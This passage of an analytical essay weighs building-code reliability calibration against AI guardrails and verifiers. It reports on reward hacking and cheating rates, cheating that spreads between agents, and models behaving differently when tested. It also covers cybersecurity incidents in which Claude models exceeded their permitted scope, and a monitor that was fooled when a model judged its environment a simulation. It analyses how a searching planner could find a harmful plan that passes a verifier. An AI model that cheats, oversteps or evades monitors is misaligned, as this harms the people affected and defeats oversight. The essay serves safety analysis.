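Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a ten-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, called arms, with unknown rewards. Each arm has a visible list of ten features, each present or absent, and a hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and random noise makes each reward vary around that average. If a single reward exceeds a certain limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues wanted reward and safety to conflict, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion. Episodes last at most 25 steps and end early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

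The agent starts with equal belief in each of the 1,024 possible hidden vectors, so the true one has a prior weight of 1/1,024. With δ = 0.01, the bound then requires α below about 10⁻⁵.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with different guardrails and several values of C:

- A "cheating" guardrail that knew the true vector had almost no deaths when C was small. At C = 0.1 deaths were common, since 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk add up to a 93% chance of an explosion.
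- A guardrail that averaged over all the theories had no deaths at small C. At larger values it died often and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
- With α close to 1, the plausibility guardrail rarely rejected anything and died often. Up to a point the extra risk also brought extra reward, but at C = 0.1 early deaths began to reduce it.
- With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so both deaths and reward were low, even at larger C.
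- With middling α, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

At the theorem's value of 10⁻⁵, the guardrail rejects almost everything. Before the first pull all 1,024 theories are tied, so a cutoff this low admits every one of them, including the theory that all ten features pay. The explosion limit, set at the average reward of the best arm, is about 4.1. With C at 0.1, an arm can then pass only if it has two features or fewer. In about 57% of episodes no arm has so few features, and the episode ends before the first pull.

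This was a favourable case for the theorem, because the experimenters drew the true vector from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. They knew the prior weight of the truth exactly. The value of α that gave a guarantee still left the agent with little to do, while the values that allowed useful work had weaker guarantees or none. (At high α the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of the more dangerous arms.)

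### How the two methods correspond

The parameters b and α play the part of partial safety factors, and most other elements of code calibration have a counterpart as well.

| Element of code calibration | Counterpart in a pessimistic world model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limit state | The harm named in the specification or, for the coverage parameter, any event that has never happened | Designers can often define it, and the coverage theorem works without a definition |
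| Probability distributions of load and strength | Posterior weights of the competing theories | Computable in principle once someone has chosen a prior |
| Characteristic value | The average harm prediction | Computable in principle, but contains no caution |
| Design point | The theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm | Hard to find among many theories |
| Partial safety factor | The coverage parameter b or the cutoff α | Free for designers to choose |
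| Target reliability | The bound (1 − b)/w, or δ together with C | Free for society to choose |
| Reference period | The system's lifetime for b and δ, a single action for C | Follows from the theorems |
| Representative design situations | None, since the theorems cover all situations at once | Missing |
| Measure of closeness | None, since the theorems attach no cost to needless refusals | Missing |
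| Controls on gross error | The assumption that the true theory is on the list | Nobody can check it |
| Test data that fix the size of the margin | The prior weight of the true theory, or of its doomsday copy | Nobody can measure it |

The analogy with the design point is closer than it may look. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for independent observations from an unchanging source. It uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. If harm occurred, that theory would be the most likely explanation, just as the design point is the most likely way for a beam to fail. This bound needs no cutoff, but it holds only after enough data, and the theorem does not specify how much.

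Without a measure of closeness, the theorems only limit harm from above, so a designer who follows them has no reason to stop short of refusing everything. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

### The weight of the truth

Both theorems connect a pessimism parameter to a failure probability, but the connection depends on a prior weight, which has no counterpart in materials testing. Engineers can measure how much steel strength varies by breaking as many specimens as they need, but nobody can sample many worlds and count how often theory C is true.

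Engineers' estimates can be wrong too. If the logarithm of the load on the beam designed for a β of 3.8 has a standard deviation of 0.35, rather than the 0.30 used in the design, failure is almost six times as likely as calculated. But further measurements of snow or wind can reveal that error and limit how large it is likely to be.

The prior weight has no such limit. A common choice of prior halves a model's weight for each additional bit needed to describe it. A weight of 10⁻⁶ then corresponds to a model about 20 bits long. A model of 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of plain text, gets a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. For that model, 1 − b would have to be 10⁻³⁰⁶ to hold the failure probability to 10⁻⁵. Any serious model of a power grid would be longer, so 1 − b would have to be even smaller.

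Cohen and Hutter answer that the prior weight is "less of a bother than it appears" because the agent can watch the mentor act for a long time before it takes charge. The weights it has learned by then become its new prior, in which the true model's weight could be quite large. This is the best available reply because evidence can raise a weight by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

However, the bound on unprecedented events depends on the weight of the doomsday model. Watching the mentor cannot change the ratio of that weight to the true model's, because the two models make identical predictions until the event happens. If adding the event to the true model's description takes 30 more bits, the ratio under the same prior is about 10⁻⁹. Even an agent that put nearly all its belief in the true model and its close copies would need 1 − b to be about 10⁻¹⁴.

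The cutoff α depends only on the true theory's own weight, so observation helps more there. But observation can't rule out rival theories that match the truth wherever the mentor went and differ only elsewhere, which is where an unfamiliar danger would be. An analyst also can't determine the true theory's improved weight from the agent's beliefs, because seeing that one theory now holds 90% of the weight doesn't show whether it is the true one.

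Designers can also get a known weight by using a finite list of equally weighted theories, as in the bandit example. With N theories, each has weight 1/N, and the cutoff α must be below δ/N. Designers can use this rule if the true theory is on the list. A grid model with 20 unknown quantities, each allowed ten values, yields 10²⁰ theories and requires a cutoff below δ × 10⁻²⁰. A shorter list allows a more practical cutoff but is more likely to omit the true theory.

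An agent's beliefs may never settle if the true theory is not among those it considers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent that considers only two theories of a fair coin, one that it favours heads and one that it favours tails by the same amount. The agent's belief swings between the two forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each in turn. Bengio and colleagues hope that future bounds will need only partial explanations, so that no single theory has to be right about everything. They also note that any practical version will use neural networks to estimate the theories' weights, and that an agent might learn to exploit the errors in those estimates.

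### A guarantee without the truth in it

The main successor to this work comes from LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a predictor that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio proposes using it as a guardrail that rejects an agent's action if harm is likely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal safety case.

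Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold amount compared with withholding it. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. (The paper calls this threshold α, but it is unrelated to the plausibility cutoff.) With a threshold of 0.69, an answer may almost double the odds of harm, for example from 1 to 2 in 100,000 or from 1 to 2 in 100. An engineer's target limits the absolute probability of harm, so converting between the threshold and the target requires an estimate of the risk when the answer is withheld. Small increases can also add up over many answers, so the paper sets a separate limit for the whole deployment but leaves open how to divide it among individual releases.

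The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss (overall error). The second is the factor by which training could increase that fraction. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because serious harm would need many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards them. In their example, harm requires a chatbot guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users, with a 1% chance of each error. If the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The example is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. If one blind spot caused all the errors, the probability would stay near 1%.

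This bound does not include the prior weight of the truth, because the paper measures harm by the ideal Bayesian posterior rather than by what really happens. It contains two other quantities that, by the paper's own account, nobody can compute directly in practice. The paper also has to assume that a guardrail using the ideal posterior would itself be safe enough. LawZero summarises the result as showing no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but accuracy here means closeness to that posterior. The theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant dangers, which the paper acknowledges is a separate question.

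## How much does the lack of failure statistics matter?

Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to calibrate against. Engineers who give a beam a 1 in 14,000 chance of failing in a year can draw on evidence from a large stock of standing buildings. No comparable evidence supports an estimate that an AI grid controller will cause a blackout on one evening in 100,000, so that number looks like a guess, as does any degree of pessimism derived from it.

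Code committees mostly don't work from counts of collapses, although this objection assumes they do. They use the variation in loads and strengths, which they can measure without any building collapsing, and the reliability they calculate for accepted older designs. The absence of recorded AI catastrophes is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems, but AI safety also lacks most of what committees use instead of collapse records.

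### What a code's failure probability means

The failure probabilities behind building codes are notional, as the β of 7.4 for a brick wall showed. Sørensen writes that when the probability models depend heavily on judgement, the estimated reliability is "a measure for comparison only". Vrouwenvelder explains in *Reliability based structural design* (2014) that engineers usually have too little information to treat these numbers as frequencies, so they generally interpret them as degrees of belief.

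A notional probability can be badly wrong and still do its job. Take the beam designed for a β of 3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for the logarithm of strength and 0.30 for the logarithm of load. Suppose the true figure for load is 0.40. The median strength is still 3.58 times the median load, so the real reliability index is

β = ln 3.58 / √(0.15² + 0.40²) ≈ 1.275 / 0.427 ≈ 3.0

The failure probability rises about twentyfold, from about 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 700. An error of this size is plausible, since Sørensen gives 20% to 40% as the typical scatter of variable loads. The same proportional error in the scatter of strength (0.20 where the designer assumed 0.15) would raise the failure probability only about threefold.

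How much the load error matters depends on how the target was chosen. Suppose the committee chose 3.8 because existing beams had a calculated β of 3.8 under the same mistaken 0.30. Their true β is also 3.0, and people have been content with them. The error then cancels, because new beams that reach a calculated 3.8 will be as safe as the existing ones.

The cancellation is imperfect when the new design differs from the old. If the new beams use a material whose strength has a spread of 0.25, their real β is about 3.1, and their failure probability is a little over half that of the old beams. This discrepancy is still small compared with a factor of twenty.

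The errors do not cancel in this way when the public has chosen a limit of 1 in 100,000 for its own sake. If the world model understates the scatter, the real risk exceeds the limit by the full amount of the error. A guaranteed safe AI programme that took its target from public deliberation would therefore need probabilities that are correct in absolute terms, which building codes do not require.

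### The failures that calibration leaves out

Most structural failures have causes that the reliability calculation doesn't include. Ellingwood (1987), in *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability*, attributes most failures and most of the damage costs to errors in planning, design, construction and use, and only a minority to random variation in loads and materials. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, reviewed 216 publications and cited many studies that attribute 60% to 90% of failures to human error.

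Taken at face value, those percentages mean that structures fail 2.5 to 10 times as often as they would from loads and strengths alone, and that perfect safety factors could prevent at most 10% to 40% of failures. A generous margin absorbs some mistakes, but it doesn't change how often people make them or how large they are.

The percentages probably overstate individuals' role. Ren and colleagues complain that investigators in construction tend to stop once they have found somebody's error, without asking what led to it, such as a design check that nobody had budgeted for. Their criticism changes who is to blame, but safety factors still don't address these failures.

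Engineers deal with these causes separately. Quality assurance is meant to catch errors, and robustness rules are meant to stop local damage, whatever its cause, from spreading through the building. Vrouwenvelder thinks that unforeseeable hazards are very rare and that forgotten or underestimated ones matter more.

Aviation, a field closer to AI, shows the same pattern. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that all accidents of modern aircraft have come from requirements that failed to cover a hazard, and none from a failure of verification. In the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the requirements did not cover the failure of a single sensor.

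An AI gatekeeper could fail in the same way if its verifier were sound but its world model left out the possibility that gas pipes freeze. Bloomfield and Rushby find that guaranteed safe AI explicitly addresses only three of the eight steps they list for engineering a critical system, and hazard analysis is not one of them. Calibration doesn't account for missing hazards in buildings either, so this gap is no reason to reject the method for AI. But a calibrated gatekeeper would need an equivalent of site inspections, and its calculated failure probability would leave out what may be the largest share of the risk.

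### Three things a code committee has

Half of the data on component scatter already exists for the grid, since operators have years of records on demand, wind and equipment faults. Errors in the estimated scatter show up quickly in such records. If the spread of the beam's load is really 0.40, then 20 years of yearly maximum loads have only about a 7% chance of showing a spread of 0.30 or less, and 50 years have about a 0.6% chance. Finding the error by waiting for collapses would take much longer, because even at the higher failure rate a single beam would last about 700 years on average.

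The other half concerns the AI controller. Analysts would need to know how often it meets each kind of difficult situation and how often it issues a bad order when it does. These quantities roughly correspond to load and strength. Developers could collect the first from operating logs and the second from tests.

Guaranteed safe AI has no past designs that society already accepts as a standard to match, but for some narrow tasks, past human decisions could serve instead. Analysts could run the past decisions of a human control room through the same world model used for the AI, calculate the notional probability of a blackout, and require the AI to do at least as well. Many errors in the model would then cancel, as they do for beams.

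Errors in the world model would cancel in a comparison between the AI and human operators only where both are exposed to the same errors. If the model is wrong about conditions that human operators always avoid, and the AI runs the grid in those conditions, the difference won't show up in the comparison. If an AI does something no institution has done before, there is also no predecessor for it to match.

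A building code covers thousands of similar beams that mostly fail for separate reasons, so engineers can learn about the rest from experience with some of them. Copies of one AI model share their flaws, and developers often replace the model within months. More deployment therefore adds less information than you would expect from the number of copies. Keeping a version unchanged for years would help, but developers would have to forgo improvements, including safety improvements.

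Component data are the easiest of the three to build up. A record of accepted practice could grow slowly in fields such as grid control, where the task stays much the same while the controllers change.

### What trials without a failure can show

Testing the whole system might make component data unnecessary, but it takes many trials to show that a failure rate is very low. If each trial independently has probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate above p with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, which requires about 3/p trials without a failure.

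Supporting a claimed rate of 1 blackout in 100,000 evenings would take about 300,000 evenings without a blackout, or 820 years in one region. If one blackout occurs, the requirement rises to about 470,000 evenings. A thousand regions could record 300,000 evenings without a blackout in ten months, but this would count only if the regions fail independently and nobody changes the controller.

Two papers from 1993 describe the limits of this kind of evidence for software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers the very low failure rates required of flight-control systems. By the rule above, a single system would have to run for about 340,000 years to show a rate of one failure per billion hours.

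They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the versions vote. The combination looks very reliable if the versions fail independently, but establishing that independence takes the same impractical amount of testing that the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the problem in Bayesian terms. If an analyst starts with no information about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

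t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A controller that has run for ten years without failure therefore has an even chance of running ten more without one. An analyst who starts out more confident will get a higher probability, but needs separate evidence to justify that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered other sources of evidence, including good development practice, and concluded that combining them helps but is not enough.

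These limits apply to beams too. Nobody has loaded 40,000 identical beams for a year each to confirm a failure probability of 7 in 100,000. Engineers instead measure strength and load separately and combine them in a limit-state formula that they have good physical reasons to trust. No such formula relates an AI system's measured properties to the probability of catastrophe. The world model is supposed to provide one, so its accuracy matters more than the length of any test.

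Independence is also doubtful for AI systems that communicate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

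A network like that is not 256 separate trials. If one bad example can make many agents misbehave, a long run without failures may mean only that no bad example has appeared yet.

### The AI data that now exist

Minor misbehaviour by AI systems is common enough to count. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

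The test covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, so the estimates are rough. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval is narrow enough to separate the best models from the worst, but wide for a calculation that multiplies several such numbers.

These rates measure the chance that a model cheats in a scenario researchers chose, but not how often such scenarios arise in real work, much like laboratory strength tests without wind records. Gray Swan also published reports on four new models between 12 and 18 November 2026, so the rates soon go out of date.

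Changing the audit method can change the measured failure rate a lot. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. Under the baseline instructions, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of one set of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts in another. The three percentages don't all have the same denominator, and the audits covered different models, which is part of why failure rates are hard to estimate.

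Instructions matter as well. A prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure reduced the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, yet some of the prompts made four of the models cheat more. An engineer would struggle with a steel whose strength depended on how someone had worded the order. (Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.)

The denominator problem is most severe for serious incidents. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In the most worrying one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. A month later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined tests by the UK AI Security Institute,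 a government body, in which the same model went beyond the permitted scope and affected real people and organisations.

Together with a simulation that Anthropic built afterwards, these reports allow four different estimates:

| What the analyst counts | Result | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents in Anthropic's widest search | 4 in 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| Severe incidents in its first search, limited to cyber tests that might have had internet access | 3 in 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
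| Runs with unsanctioned actions in the British tests | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 in a simulated copy of the repository incident | Reported as a percentage | 4 in 5 |

The rates differ by a factor of about 100 million, partly because they count different models and different kinds of behaviour. But most of the 481 million transcripts also gave the model no opportunity to attack anything, whereas the simulation presented one every time. A useful estimate would multiply the frequency of such opportunities by the chance of misbehaviour in each. The table gives a fair idea of that chance for one model in one type of exercise, but very little idea of how often an AI running a power grid would have such opportunities.

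All four incidents in the September assessment also began with a human error. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. A calibration based only on the model's behaviour would not have accounted for that error, just as a safety factor for steel does not account for a builder's mistake.

### From minor failures to severe ones

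Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate the chance of accidents that almost never happen. One of their methods, precursor analysis, uses events that could have become accidents but did not. In 1977, for example, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio recovered after a relief valve stuck open. A similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and part of the core melted.

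The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how close each such event came to damaging a reactor core. If a backup pump fails, for example, analysts calculate the chance that the remaining safety systems would also have failed. They count the event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least 1 in a million. Adding up these chances and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives a rough accident rate. Ten precursors in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, would suggest one accident per 100,000 reactor-years.

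The method works only if severe failures have the same causes as minor ones. There is some evidence that they do in AI. Anthropic found two faults behind its incidents: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It had already described milder forms of both, including an earlier model's search for users' login details, and it judged that the incidents did not reveal a new kind of misalignment. Yet its audits before release gave no warning of problems this severe, and nobody had a way to estimate the probability of severe failures from the milder ones.

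AI developers and evaluators are now reporting more precursors. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of lesser misbehaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach protected data. It rates the real-world impact as minimal. The evaluation organisation METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception.

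A much larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has 3,607 unverified reports from users. An automated classifier rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe. This decline is a poor basis for estimating how often catastrophes would happen, because people choose which incidents to report, the collection doesn't count the tasks that went well, and the trend provides no evidence about harms far larger than any in the data.

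Precursor analysis avoids some of this guesswork by tracing how a minor failure could become a severe one, which requires estimating how likely each remaining safeguard is to fail. Anthropic took a step in this direction by checking whether its defences would have stopped three of the incidents. The filters that block cyberattacks in a released model would have stopped all three, and those that block dangerous autonomous actions would have stopped two. A newer monitor that checks the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation.

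That last result affects the calculation of failure rates. Suppose a grid controller proposes 50 orders a year that would overload a line, the gatekeeper misses 1 in 100 of them, and the line's automatic protection fails 1 time in 1,000. If the two safeguards fail independently, the expected rate is one blackout every 2,000 years. If the controller and the gatekeeper both rely on the same wrong figure for the line's capacity, the gatekeeper approves all 50 orders, and the expected rate is one blackout every 20 years.

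## Does calibration hold against an intelligent adversary?

Engineers can measure loads and strengths separately and combine them as independent quantities because how hard the wind blows does not depend on how strong a building is. An attacker, however, can look at the margin first and then choose the load. An AI system that searches for plans its verifier will accept can do the same, even if nobody built it to attack anything.

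For the beam designed for a β of 3.8, the spread of ln R − ln Q is 0.335 if load and strength are independent. If heavier loads tended to fall on weaker beams, with a correlation of −0.5, the spread would rise to about 0.40 and β would fall to 3.2, making failure about nine times as likely. With a correlation of −1, failure would be about 32 times as likely as in the independent case.

Even then, the loads would come from the same distribution as before, but an attacker's loads need not. The beam's median strength is 3.6 times the median load. An attacker who can apply four times the median load will break about three-quarters of such beams, so the risk depends mostly on whether such an attack happens.

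### Searching for a plan that passes

Suppose a randomly drawn plan has a probability p of 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ of being harmful and still passing the verifier. That corresponds to a β of 4.8. A planner that submits one random plan will almost never do harm this way. But if it searches n independent plans, the chance of finding at least one that is harmful and passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A search through 10,000 plans has a 0.8% chance of finding such a plan. A search through 1.26 million finds one on average and has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. A grid controller that considers 1,000 candidate orders for each five-minute decision would consider 1.26 million in less than five days.

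Designers could raise the target β. To bring the chance for the whole search back to 7.9 × 10⁻⁷, the probability for each plan would have to be about 6 × 10⁻¹³, which corresponds to a β of about 7.1. For the beam, that means a median strength about 11 times the median load, compared with 5 times for a β of 4.8. An engineer could build such a beam, but the calculated probability would be about as credible as the one for the brick wall with a β of 7.4.

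The calculation assumes the plans are independent. Plans that share most of their steps tend to pass or fail together, so a million small variations on one plan may amount to far fewer independent attempts. It also assumes the planner draws plans at random, which a capable planner would not do. A planner that can see which changes bring a rejected plan closer to acceptance may need only hundreds of attempts. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They cite ChatGPT, which its developers evaluated for months before release. Users got around its safety precautions within a day of release.

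The 63% is the chance that the search comes across a harmful plan that passes. For that plan to cause harm, the planner must also submit it. A hostile planner that can recognise such a plan would submit it, but one that picks at random among the accepted plans would be no more dangerous after a long search than after a short one.

### A planner with no hostile aim

But planners usually pick the accepted plan that looks best, not a random one, and an error in the world model can make a plan look better than it is. Suppose the grid model overstates the capacity of one line. Orders that send more power down that line look safe, and they also look cheap because they avoid starting an expensive plant elsewhere. A controller designed only to save money will tend to choose them.

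A simple model shows the size of the effect. Each plan's predicted saving is its true saving, measured from the average, plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. For a plan picked at random, the average error is zero. For the plan with the highest predicted saving out of 1,000, the prediction overstates the saving by an average of about 2.3 standard deviations of the error. Out of a million plans, the average overstatement is about 3.4 standard deviations. The search does find better plans, but on average half of the winning plan's predicted advantage is error.

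This threatens safety only where the error that makes a plan attractive also hides harm, as with the overstated line. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a learned world model predicts too optimistically, even without an attacker. The survey also cites deliberate attacks on every stage of a world model's use, from training data to later updates.

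Testing the model on typical plans will therefore tend to overstate its accuracy on the plan the planner submits. Conformal margins have the same weakness, because the plan that scored best out of thousands is not exchangeable with plans picked at random.

### How engineers design for deliberate attack

Engineers do calculate safety factors for bombs. Stewart (2019), in *Airblast Variability and Reliability-Based Design for Protective Structures*, splits the yearly probability of failure into two parts:

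P(failure) = P(explosion) × P(failure, given the explosion)

Load factors affect only the second part. The analyst specifies a vehicle bomb of a certain size at a certain distance, and the engineer multiplies the predicted blast pressure by a factor large enough that the real pressure probably won't exceed the result. In one of Stewart's cases, the factor is 1.54 for 90% confidence, 1.72 for 95% and 2.11 for 99%. The usual American design manual uses a load factor of 1.0 and adds 20% to the mass of explosive, but Stewart found little or no evidence for that margin.

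Experiments support part of this calculation. *Spatial Variability of Explosive Blast Loading and its Effect on Disproportionate Collapse* (Stewart, 2023) describes 90 field trial explosions in which blast loads varied by up to 20% either way, although the charge and distance stayed the same. It then considers a vehicle bomb of a specified size, 10 metres from a ten-storey building. A conventional building has a 22% chance of collapse, while one designed for that bomb, with columns about 2.2 times as strong, has a chance of about 1 in a million.

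This is proper calibration, but it covers only the scatter around an already specified attack. As Stewart and Netherton write in *Reliability-Based Design Load Factors for Explosive Blast Loading* (2014), the decision maker selects the reliability "for a specific blast loading scenario". A wrong scenario can quickly use up the margin. In Stewart's 2019 paper, one column is designed, without extra safety factors, for an accident at an explosives store 80 metres away. If the real distance is 60 metres, the column is almost certain to fail, and an attacker, unlike a store, would try to get closer.

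The probability of the explosion matters even more. For large US government and defence buildings, Stewart estimates about 8 vehicle-bomb attacks per million buildings per year and a 15% chance that the bomb goes off, which makes roughly 1 explosion per million. Even a building that was certain to collapse in an explosion would therefore meet his target of a 1.3 in a million failure probability per year. He also cites Ellingwood's suggestion of 1 in 10,000 per year for important buildings under a specific threat, which would require the chance of collapse in an explosion to be below 1.3%. So the estimated chance of attack determines whether the building needs any protection, and neither estimate changes with how well protected the building is.

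Another approach doesn't need the scenario. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Design of Buildings to Resist Progressive Collapse* (2009), revised in 2024, is a standard for American defence buildings of three or more storeys. In one of its methods, engineers delete a column from a computer model of the building and check whether the rest can carry the load across the gap, then repeat this for columns in several critical places. They don't have to estimate what destroyed the column or how likely that was. The commentary to an earlier edition, the US Department of Defense's *UFC 4-023-03* (2005), calls the requirements "threat-independent" and says they are not meant to prevent the initial damage. However, someone still had to decide how much damage to assume, and a building that can lose any one column may collapse if it loses two neighbouring ones.

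Nuclear regulators specify the attacker instead. *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains how a state should do this. A design basis threat describes the intentions and capabilities of the adversaries against whom operators must protect a facility. These include insiders as well as outsiders, according to the IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)*. The description serves as a characteristic value for attackers, but it comes from a threat assessment rather than a percentile of measured data. The 2021 guide has separate sections on threats beyond the design basis and on keeping the description valid.

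An AI gatekeeper could have a design basis threat too. For example, its designers could assume that the planner can try a million plans against an exact copy of the verifier. They could then use the search calculation to work out how rare it must be for a plan to be harmful and still pass, though they would have to defend the figure of one million.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that analysts should not try to put a single probability on an attack. It criticises the US Department of Homeland Security, which multiplied the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences, much as engineers do for accidents.

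One objection is that an estimate can become wrong once the attacker learns it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work. He chooses the middle one, so the two attacks the experts ranked most likely now have a probability of zero.

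Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can do his own research. In another example, he chooses between two ports, and both sides believe that an attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B. A successful attack on an unprotected port would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000.

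A conventional analysis predicts an attack on B and recommends protecting B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would succeed, there is a 40% chance that he learns it would fail and attacks A instead. Protecting B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives, and protecting both saves 576,000. The defender's 60% was a good estimate of the chance that an attack on B would succeed, but the attacker acts on better information.

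Records of past attacks can also mislead. In a third example, elite attackers mostly chose type A attacks and ordinary attackers mostly chose type B. Within each group, B succeeded about twice as often as A, but overall 46% of A attacks succeeded and only 11% of B attacks, which made A look like the greater weakness. Strengthening the defences against A would push attackers towards B and roughly double their success rate. Statistics on which attacks got past an AI verifier could mislead in the same way.

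Adversarial risk analysis tries to keep using probabilities while accounting for attackers who respond to the defender. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents it as an answer to the weaknesses of both conventional risk analysis and game theory. The method's central change is to make the probability of an event conditional on the defender's actions (*Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, 2021).

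*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes how a defender can choose a defence without knowing what the attacker wants or believes. She represents the attacker's goals and beliefs with probability distributions. For each possible defence, she simulates many attackers drawn from those distributions and works out the best attack for each. If 300 of 1,000 simulated attackers would tamper with the grid's sensors under one defence, she gives that attack a probability of 30%. Under another defence it might be 5%. She then picks the defence with the best expected result.

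Banks and colleagues object that game theory assumes the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible, which leads to "pessimistic and expensive solutions". Their method requires less protection when attackers are likely to be careless or poorly informed. It also seems to work when the analyst has a reasonable idea of what the opponent is like. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) applies it to a convoy choosing a route through a city during an insurgency and finds that modelling the opponent helps, but this was a simulation, so the researchers also decided what kind of opponent the convoy faced.

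This answers the complaint that attack probabilities ignore the defence, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about knowledge. One critic said that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, also from 2011, Brown and Cox reply that analysts cannot do this when the terrorists know more than the analysts do.

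A distribution over what human attackers might know seems a workable compromise, because an analyst can at least list the possibilities, such as whether the attacker knows that port B is vulnerable. To model an AI planner that exploits an error in the world model, the analyst would have to simulate the discovery of an error she hasn't found. If she could do that reliably, she could correct the model instead. Banks and colleagues also cite evidence that people rarely reason more than two steps ahead about what an opponent thinks they think, and an AI planner may not share that limit.

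### Covering every behaviour in a set

Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence that does best in the worst case over a set of possible attack probabilities. Guaranteed safe AI can do without attack probabilities, because the verifier can check a plan against every behaviour in a set. Dalrymple and colleagues already recommend such sets for human behaviour, which includes an attacker's.

This is the best response to the search problem. If the set includes the way the world really behaves and the verifier makes no mistakes, no plan that breaks the specification can pass, however many plans are searched. The remaining risk, that the set omits the truth, doesn't grow with the number of plans, whereas in the search calculation every extra plan added to the danger. The bound that Bengio and colleagues prove for the plausibility cutoff has the same advantage, because it covers every action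 at once. But if the set does omit the truth, a capable planner may well find an unsafe plan that passes, so designers should count any omission as a failure.

The cost of this protection can be high. Suppose a region has 50,000 car chargers that draw 7 kilowatts each, and each one is on half the time, independently of the rest. Average demand is 175 megawatts. To cover random variation at a β of 4.8, the grid needs only about 4 megawatts in reserve. Now suppose an attacker can switch on some of the chargers at will, while the others continue to vary at random:

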